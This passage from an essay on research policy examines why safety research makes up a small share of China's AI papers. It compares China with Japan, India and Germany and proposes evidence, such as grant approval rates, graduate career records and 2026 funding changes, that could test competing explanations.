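Comparison with other countries makes it harder to attribute China's low share of safety papers to anything peculiar to China. Safety's share of AI papers is about as low in Japan and India, although neither country has China's political system or its rules on chatbots. Germany has no AI company on the scale of Google or OpenAI, yet its share is not far below that of the United States.

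The same factors that keep the share low in Japan and India may also keep it low in China. These could be the mix of subjects within AI, or weaker ties to the research communities in North America and Europe where the field first grew. China's laws and priorities could still matter, since countries can have the same low share for different reasons. But if they explain most of the gap, Japan's low share needs a separate explanation.

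### What evidence would decide between the explanations?

The most useful figures would be how many safety proposals Chinese researchers submit to the National Natural Science Foundation and what share it approves. If researchers submit many and the foundation rejects nearly all of them, its priorities are the obstacle. If it approves them as often as other proposals but receives very few, the cause is more likely a lack of interest or career opportunities.

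Researchers could use career records to test the part of Corvino's argument that depends most on personal acquaintance. They could check what Chinese and American doctoral students who wrote about AI safety were doing five years later. Corvino would expect far more of the Chinese graduates to have moved to other subjects. Researchers could also survey those who left to find out whether they had lost interest or failed to find a job.

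If content rules steer research, the share of Chinese safety papers that deal with forbidden or harmful output should have risen after 2023, and risen more at companies, which have to file, than at universities.

The 2026 funding changes will also help test whether money explains the difference. China's additional grants for young scientists are not reserved for AI safety. If safety's share of these scientists' AI papers rises over the next few years, many of them probably wanted to study safety but lacked the money. Western donations are set to roughly triple in 2026, mostly for the narrower kind of safety research. If donations are as important as Corvino thinks, American output of frontier safety papers should be growing faster than China's by 2027 or 2028.
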